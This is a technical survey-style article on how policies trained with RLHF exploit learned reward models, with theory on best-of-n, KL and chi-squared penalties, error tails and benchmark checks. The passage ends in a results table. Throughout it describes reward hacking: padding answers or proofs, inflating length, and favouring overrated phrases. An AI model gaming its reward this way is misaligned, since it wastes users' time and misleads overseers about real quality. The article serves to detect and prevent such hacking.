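# Detecting reward hacking in learned reward models before online reinforcement learning

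## Reward models and how a policy comes to exploit them

Reward hacking occurs when a reinforcement learning system raises its training score without getting better at the task the score stands for. In language models, it is most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's behaviour using people's judgements of its answers. People cannot judge every answer generated during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and training that heavily optimises the score tends to find these errors.

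The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers measure how far it drifts by comparing it with the reference policy, a frozen copy from before training. The reward model's output is the proxy reward. Developers can rarely measure their true objective directly, so they check the proxy against a gold reward, a more trusted measure such as human judgement, verified correctness or a stronger reward model kept out of training. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. A full run is expensive, so developers have reason to look for the reward model's weaknesses before starting one.

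### Training a reward model

The usual raw material is a pile of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The standard construction, as described by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, it puts the probability of the annotator's choice at

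$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the training loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One response gives the time in a sentence, and another gives the same time within four paragraphs about altitude and egg sizes. The reward model scores the short answer 1.0 and the long one 2.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the long answer with probability 0.73. If the annotator chose the long answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose the short one, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the update raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's.

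Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, advise interpreting such a model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces. The added constant could even differ for every prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 on one question therefore need not mean a better answer than 1.5 on another.

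For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can instead train an outcome reward model on individual solutions labelled correct or incorrect, rather than on pairs. The model learns to predict at every token whether the solution will end in the right answer. Because the label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is labelled correct. A process reward model addresses this by scoring each step, commonly as incorrect, neutral or correct. Developers must then combine the step scores into one number, and their choice of method affects how a policy can exploit the model. For example, if nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the mean is 0.87 and the minimum is 0.10. A policy can therefore raise the mean by padding a broken proof with trivial true statements, but the padding does not raise the minimum.

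A generative reward model is a language model that reads a response and written instructions for judging it, then writes a verdict. Lambert reports that these judges tend to trail purpose-trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. They are cheaper than human annotators, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then optimises against the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

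### What training does with the score

Most RLHF methods aim at some version of one objective, the proxy reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

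$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained policy is to produce each response than the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and increases as they diverge. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

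In the egg example, suppose the reference policy gives the short and long answers half the time each, and training raises the long answer's share to 90%. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, and the average proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 1.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is under 0.04, far less than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the training objective favors the shift even though the long answer tells the user nothing more about eggs.

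Liu and colleagues give an exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the egg example, the long answer has a probability of 73% at β = 1 and above 99.9% at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, whether or not the move is an improvement. A β high enough to prevent the padding would also prevent much of the improvement that the reward model could produce.

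Algorithms differ in how they use the score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the main algorithm in early large-scale RLHF, converts it into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than a separate value model predicted. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and PPO clips the change to limit how far each update moves the policy. PPO requires fresh samples after each round of updates and up to four large networks at once: the policy, reference policy, reward model and value model.

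Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and weights each one by how its score compares with the group's average. If three answers about the egg score 1.0 and the long one scores 2.0, the average is 1.25, so the update favours the long answer even if a careful reader would call all four equally good.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a fixed policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, so it works on nearly any model, and one can still calculate how far the selected responses have drifted from the original distribution. It is still a form of optimisation, and Liu and colleagues warn that with a flawed reward model, a larger n makes it easier to find a response that exploits the flaw.

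Rejection sampling also generates and scores responses, but it then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones, which changes the policy. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as typical and works through a small example with five prompts and four responses each. In that example, selecting the best response per prompt gives one training example for each prompt, while selecting the five highest scores overall gives two from one prompt and none from another. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the second method relies on score differences between prompts, which the training data doesn't determine. Lambert also suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly selected responses as a control. If the reward-selected copy does no better, the reward model (or the pool of samples) has given no useful signal on those prompts.

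### From annotators' taste to the policy's habit

The egg example is invented, but real preference data show the same bias. According to research collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are overrepresented among the "chosen" answers in preference datasets, and reward models learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. This can make a policy's responses much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports RLHF experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Standard GRPO increased the average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark scored by a language model. A variant that takes length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average response of 1,178 tokens, so the extra tokens under standard GRPO were apparently not needed for the gain.

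Annotators sometimes have good reason to prefer longer responses, though, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of removing the influence of length from a reward model lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators did want the longer response. Length usually indicated quality in the responses annotators compared, but a policy optimised against the reward model can write longer responses that aren't better.

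### Hacking, error and instability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) its average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

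A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these choices in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank any two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable.

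Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is indifferent between all policies. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so testing whether a reward model is hackable reveals little. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A particular training process may never reach a policy that exploits the reward model. The definition also counts harmless reversals, in which a policy with a low proxy reward would have a high true reward. For example, solving climate change might earn a high true reward, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that does so.

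*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for unhackability clearly too restrictive and says a definition should separate reasonable proxies from scores that were never related to the goal. Another way to make the idea usable is to apply it to fewer policies. A proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. A developer can make nearly the same comparison by using a gold reward in place of the true one and checking whether the proxy rose while the gold reward fell between the start and end of optimisation. The stage at which further optimisation has this effect is called over-optimisation.

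Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include any case where responses earn a high proxy reward without a correspondingly high true value, even if the true value doesn't fall. Padding that wastes the reader's time but leaves the answer correct fits this sense better than the strict one, and a check that detects only drops in the gold reward could miss it.

Ordinary reward model error is more common than reward hacking and often harmless. Every reward model misranks some pairs of responses. When it underrates a good answer, training misses a chance to reinforce it, and overrating a bad answer has no effect if the policy never produces that answer. Reward hacking requires both an overrated response and a process that makes such responses more frequent.

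Training instability is a fault in the optimisation itself, such as a learning rate so high that the policy breaks down. It usually makes the proxy reward swing or collapse along with the quality of the text, whereas in reward hacking the proxy reward does not collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the pattern for repetitive text: the reward stays flat or climbs, KL divergence rises, the output decays into loops, and the score from an independent judge falls. The guide attributes this to hand-shaped rewards for surface features such as keywords and format, combined with a weak KL penalty, so it is evidence about hand-written scoring and applies to learned rewards only by analogy. Its advice to keep a separate judge applies well to learned rewards, because the loops look the same whatever caused them.

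Longer answers are a reason to examine the reward model, but they do not prove that it is at fault. In the length problem the guide describes, answers kept growing while often remaining correct, and the fix was to change how the training loss averages over tokens, without changing the reward.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. A good result means the model ranks responses like those in the dataset roughly as annotators do. Optimising the policy then changes which responses the reward model scores. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of response that the reward model's training data barely covered, where surface features come to dominate the score.

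A reward model's average accuracy on a test set can hide an error that the policy later exploits. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy contains a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and all other responses score the same. A test set of 1,000 pairs holds 2,000 responses and has about an 82% chance of containing no example of the phrase. One or two examples would barely change the measured accuracy. With β = 0.5, the exact solution to the optimisation multiplies the odds of the phrase by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the phrase appears in roughly 69% of responses. Real training often stops well short of that solution, and it cannot reinforce a phrase that the policy never samples. But a run that generates half a million responses would produce this phrase about fifty times even if the policy never changed.

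In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for the general problem that a reward model can have low error on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret. Regret is the gap between the true reward of the best policy available and that of the policy one gets. Fluri, Lang and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret in the worst case. However, a developer cannot tell from a test accuracy of 90% whether the error is low enough, and accuracy gives a mistake on a common response the same weight as a mistake on a highly exploitable one.

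### What "before online training" can mean

Developers can look for these weaknesses with several methods, some closer to a full reinforcement learning run than others. The least similar is to score fixed responses, perhaps edited to be longer or more confident in tone, and see how the scores change. This leaves the policy unchanged and can expose any flaw that somebody thought to look for, including one that the current policy would rarely trigger. Best-of-n sampling selects for high scores, but only among responses the current policy already produces. Fine-tuning on the selected samples changes the policy, so a second round of sampling can reveal habits that were rare in the first. The closest method is a short reinforcement learning run, with limits and stopping rules fixed in advance, done to test the reward model rather than to produce a model for use. Only this method includes the feedback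 loop in which each update changes the responses that the reward model scores next.

The computation required increases along the same path. Sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts yields 8,000 responses, which a developer can generate once, store, and score again with every new version of the reward model. A run of 1,000 updates with 512 responses each generates 512,000 responses and also requires computing gradients, and a new version of the reward model means generating the responses again. Repairs are also easier early on. A developer who finds in a static test that the reward model favors padding can collect a few hundred new comparisons and retrain it. One who finds the problem at the end of a full run must first work out whether the reward model, the β setting or the update rule caused it, then make the same repair and discard the policy.

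## What theory predicts about a flawed reward under optimisation

Best-of-n is the easiest form of optimisation to analyse, because the policy stays fixed and only the selection among its responses changes. Knowing how the true reward varies along the reward model's ranking is enough to calculate the expected true reward for any number of samples. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues set up this calculation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), and Gui, Shao and colleagues use it in *Whether or Where?* (2026) to work out when extra samples start to do harm. The theory of reinforcement learning against a flawed reward is less exact, and mostly establishes which outcomes are possible rather than predicting which will occur.

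### The best-of-n identity

For a given prompt, we can replace each response's proxy reward with its quantile u, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, the quantile of a response sampled from the policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u.

Now draw n independent responses. One at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 all score lower. Each of them does so with probability u, so all of them do with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n u^(n−1). Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true reward of best-of-n:

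$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

At n = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, so V(1) is the policy's ordinary average. The formula also holds for an average over many prompts, provided the quantiles are computed within each prompt. When scores tie, as they often will if a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 10, the formula should use the average true reward over each tied block.

This formula depends only on how the proxy reward ranks the responses, so doubling every score or squashing the scores into a narrow range changes no quantile. The exact solution for reinforcement learning also depends on the size of each score. The one-in-10,000 stock phrase from the earlier example, overrated by 5 points, ended up in 69% of responses at β = 0.5. If the reward model overrated it by only half a point, the figure would be 0.03%. Best-of-16 picks the phrase 0.16% of the time in both cases,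 and it would take about 11,600 samples per prompt to pick it 69% of the time. Best-of-n can therefore show that a bad response outranks good ones, but not how strongly reinforcement learning would favour that response.

As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 4 samples, half of the winners come from the top 16% of the ranking, and with 64, nearly half come from the top 1%.

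Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Q is 0.4 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.8 from the 50th to the 99th percentile, and 0.2 in the top 1%, where the reward model has fallen for some kind of wrong answer. The density n u^(n−1) integrates to bⁿ − aⁿ between quantiles a and b, so

$$V(n) = 0.4\,(0.5^n) + 0.8\,(0.99^n - 0.5^n) + 0.2\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Samples n | Winners from the top 1% | Expected true reward |
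|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.594 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.751 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.711 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.515 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.246 |

The true reward peaks at n = 6, and from n = 42 selection does worse than picking a response at random, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the defect, because on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, this reward model ranks the correct one higher 69.5% of the time, against 70.8% if Q stayed at 0.8 all the way to the top. The tail excess, which is the average true reward at the top of the ranking minus the overall average, is −0.394 for the top 1%.

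Real curves can have this shape. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the declines to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which are more likely to appear and be selected when more responses are sampled.

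### How often the curve can turn

An extra sample matters only if it outscores the current best. The expected gain from adding one sample to n is

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

where uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below quantile u and the newcomer lies above it. This weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the next sample's value depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling there. From this formula Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q. If true reward never falls as the proxy ranking rises, more samples never hurt. If Q rises once and then falls, V does the same or falls from the start, and once an extra sample fails to help, no later one will.

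Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim, as a theorem, that for any bounded, non-negative true reward the curve either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It could therefore improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline from the first extra sample. The theorem is too strong as stated, because the curve can turn twice. If the top 0.01% of responses in the worked example are given a true reward of 0.9, the expected true reward is 0.76 at n = 6, 0.24 at n = 500 and 0.90 at n = 50,000. Few developers will draw 50,000 samples per prompt, but averaging over prompts can also produce more than one turn at modest n. Gui and colleagues point out that a mixture of easy prompts that peak early and hard ones that peak late can have several turns even if each prompt has one.

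### The tail of the error

Why would Q turn down at the top at all? The simplest model treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error,

$$S = R + \varepsilon$$

and assumes that R has an upper and a lower limit and that the error is independent of R. A very high score then has two possible explanations, a good response or a large error. Which is more credible depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

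Suppose half of the responses are good (R = 1) and half are bad (R = 0). A good response scores s when its error is s − 1, and a bad one scores s when its error is s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score s is good are p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error. The table gives the probability that a response is good for three error distributions, each with scale 1.

| Score s | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
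|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 73% | 55% |

When errors are Gaussian, each extra unit of error that a response needs to reach a given score is less likely than the last. Almost all responses with extreme scores are therefore among the best, and Q approaches the highest possible true reward as n grows. More samples always help, but by less and less. In the good-or-bad example, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of 1/n.

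The density of a Laplace error falls by the same factor, here e, for every extra unit of error. Beyond a certain point, a higher score therefore gives no further information about the true reward. Under best-of-n, the true reward quickly levels off between the policy's average and the maximum, and further samples do not raise it.

The probability of a heavy-tailed error, such as one from a Student-t or Pareto distribution, falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. At an extreme score, an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19, so the score no longer distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Q returns to the policy's average, and so does best-of-n at large n, losing whatever it had gained at moderate n. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and half the responses good, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11. With 5 degrees of freedom, which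 gives a lighter tail, it is between 22 and 24. Tripling the size of the errors lowers the peak but hardly changes the n at which it occurs.

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination of error type and correlation between proxy and true reward. Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a rise and fall at all six correlations tested, from 0.5 to 0.95. A higher correlation made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory still predicts an eventual return to the average, but the curve was still rising at n = 512, the largest budget simulated.

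### When the worst responses have the largest errors

The weakest assumption is that a reward model's errors are independent of a response's true quality. A model trained on ordinary responses may well be less reliable on garbled or bizarre ones, many of which are bad. In that case, selecting for high reward can fail to pick good responses even if the errors are Gaussian.

If good responses score around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, again in equal numbers, then a response that scores 2 is good with probability 67%. That probability falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5. Good responses score higher on average, but nearly all of the very high scores belong to bad responses because their scores vary more. The logarithm of the Gaussian density at a score s depends on the spread through a term in s² and on the true reward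 only through a term in s, so at extreme scores the spread has more effect than the true reward.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if one level of true reward has the largest error variance, best-of-n converges to that level, even if it is far below the policy's average. In their simulations with errors largest on the worst responses, best-of-n selection still deteriorated at large n with a reward model that had 83% ranking accuracy. This is worse than the result of heavy-tailed but independent errors, which only return best-of-n to the policy's average.

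### Defects too rare to see

A defect can be severe and still have no visible effect at the n a developer tests. Suppose two reward models give the same Q everywhere except in the top fraction d of the ranking. Their best-of-n curves can differ only when the winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1-d)^n \le nd$$

If a reward model is wrong only about the fraction d of responses it scores highest, best-of-n selects one of those responses with probability at most nd. The defect can therefore lower expected true reward by at most nd times the range of the true reward. A defect in the top 1% can lower it by at most 4% of the range under best-of-4, and a defect in the top 0.01% can lower it by at most 0.64% under best-of-64, which sampling noise would normally hide. The defect stays hard to detect until n approaches 1/d, which is about 100 in the first case and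 10,000 in the second.

The rarity of a defective response gives less protection in reinforcement learning than it does when the policy is fixed, because an update that makes the response twice as likely halves the number of samples needed to see it again.

### Large proxy gains at small KL divergence

The usual defence in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty. For a true reward between 0 and some maximum R_max, a small KL divergence does limit the change. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, apply a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that the average true reward can rise by no more than

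$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The inequality also limits losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy at 0.02 nats cannot gain or lose more than 0.1. This limit does not apply to an unbounded proxy reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs them. Pick a high threshold t, take all the responses that score above it, and raise their combined probability to c/t for some constant c, leaving their relative proportions alone. These responses score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The KL cost is roughly

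$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

If the tail is heavy, the magnitude of the log tail probability grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of 1 or more, and the true reward lies between 0 and 1, small enough to ignore next to these errors. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion and average 1,500. Raising their share to 1% adds about 15 to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. Errors above 100,000 occur once in 10¹⁵ responses. Raising their share to one in 10,000 also adds about 15, but requires only 0.0024 nats. Because this changes only one response in 10,000, the true reward can move by at most 0.0001. If the errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would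 require at least 112 nats.

The construction carries over to language models because a response builds up one token at a time and its score depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some policy. The theorem removes a guarantee but does not predict a failure, because training may not find that policy. No run is likely to sample a one-in-10¹⁵ response, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They also concede that a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has bounded rewards, so "heavy-tailed" can only mean heavy over the range that matters.

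Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This result again depends heavily on independence. In their counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses more than one unit from the average and has zero-mean Gaussian errors for the mediocre ones in between. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then yields mediocre responses, because only their scores include errors large enough to reach the extremes. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation found in earlier experiments, because the reward models in their own tests seemed to have light tails.

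### Chi-squared divergence as an alternative

A different measure of drift might catch an extreme reweighting that KL divergence misses. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy's. The reward model in the worked example meets this definition of a proxy, and best-of-256 hacks it, with a true reward of 0.246 against a baseline of 0.594.

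*Correlated Proxies* argues for replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

which squares the probability ratios instead of taking their logarithms. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy at 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The one at 0.0024 nats has a divergence of about 10 million. KL divergence makes the second policy look far safer than the first, and chi-squared divergence makes it look far worse.

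Correlation and chi-squared divergence fit together for a simple reason. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy reward plus a remainder, uncorrelated with the proxy, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at divergence χ² can shift the average of that remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), which gives

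$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r \times \text{proxy gain} \;-\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

If a policy raises the proxy reward by 0.9 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.12 standard deviations when r = 0.8. When r = 0.5, the lower bound is −0.42, which does not guarantee any improvement.

*Correlated Proxies* compares the two penalties in four settings. One is RLHF. The other three, traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, use hand-written rewards, so they are relevant to learned reward models only by analogy. The chi-squared penalty tended to be less sensitive to the choice of its strength and often led to a higher true reward. It applies to the distribution of situations and actions that a policy visits, and estimating this in the experiments required an additional network. Using the guarantee also requires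 knowing the correlation r, which a developer can only estimate by collecting gold rewards on the reference policy's responses.

### Why an accurate reward model can still train poorly

These results concern what a policy gains or loses once it has moved, but a reward model can also fail by hardly moving the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the spread of the proxy reward over the current policy's likely responses to a given prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the likely ones, with large differences only among responses the policy almost never produces.

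With low variance, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, so the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that misranks almost every pair of responses. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good response much higher than all the others.

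In their experiments, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Five proxies differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth ranked every pair exactly as the gold reward did, but with compressed gaps, which gave it a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on this proxy raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training directly on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models, one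 of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy should not be taken as a general finding.

Accuracy still matters for reward hacking. In longer runs on the proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's own tended to cause hacking. In a second set of experiments, a public reward model with low accuracy had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, without a matching rise in gold reward.

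If the gold reward does not fall during a short trial run, the reward model may be sound, or its scores may vary so little that the policy has barely been optimised. Best-of-n sampling cannot distinguish these cases, because it ignores the gaps between scores and a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly is always optimal for it. But a developer can compute the variance from stored samples, without gold labels, before starting the run. The result applies only to the policy that generated the samples. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can be better than another for one starting policy and worse for a different one.

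### What a finite sample leaves open

Using the error classes requires knowing a particular reward model's error tail, which no finite sample can establish. Gui and colleagues prove that for any reward model, number of samples K and tolerance, there is another possible Q whose best-of-n curve stays within that tolerance up to n = K but eventually falls back to the policy's average. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones is enough to produce such a case. A curve still rising at n = 256 is therefore evidence only about n up to 256, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating further.

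Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. The result for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, scored with the same model, was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama, but would raise average proxy reward by less than 0.03. This is mild evidence against the catastrophic case for this reward model, but the search covered only a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

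These measurements also describe the proxy reward rather than its error. A light-tailed proxy usually means light-tailed errors, but it does not show whether those errors are independent of quality, and optimisation fails in both the Gaussian example and the counterexample of Kwa and colleagues even though the tails are light. Checking for independence requires gold rewards for the highest-scoring responses. Labelling need not be expensive, since a developer who wants 100 responses from the top 0.01% has to generate and score a million samples but label only those 100. Even then, the labels describe responses from the policy that generated them, which online training will change.

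## What benchmark scores and disagreement between reward models reveal

Collecting gold rewards for a policy's own responses takes time, so developers usually start with labels that others have already collected. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with a better ("chosen") response and one or more worse ("rejected") ones. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, and random guessing gets 50%.

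*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs the chosen response with three rejected ones for most of its prompts, and counts a success only if the chosen response outscores all three. Random guessing would score 25%, and a reward model that won each comparison independently 90% of the time would score 73%, so this format leaves more room between good and perfect reward models than a single comparison would. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several right answers. For example, if the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. The best reward model tested scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions.

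The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. Few if any come from the policy that a developer plans to train, and no optimiser has selected them for high reward. Except on ties, accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how fast the policy learns and which responses it becomes more likely to produce.

### Benchmark accuracy, best-of-16 and PPO

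Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. Across seven sets of tasks, average benchmark score correlated with average task performance at 0.87. They chose a fairly weak generator because stronger models were right so often that the choice of reward model mattered less.

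The correlation may be lower on specialised tasks. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling dialogue, reports a rank correlation of 0.63 (p ≈ 0.07) between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results. Its gold measure was similarity to a counsellor's reference reply, which is a crude test of counselling.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. Its average over nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

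| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

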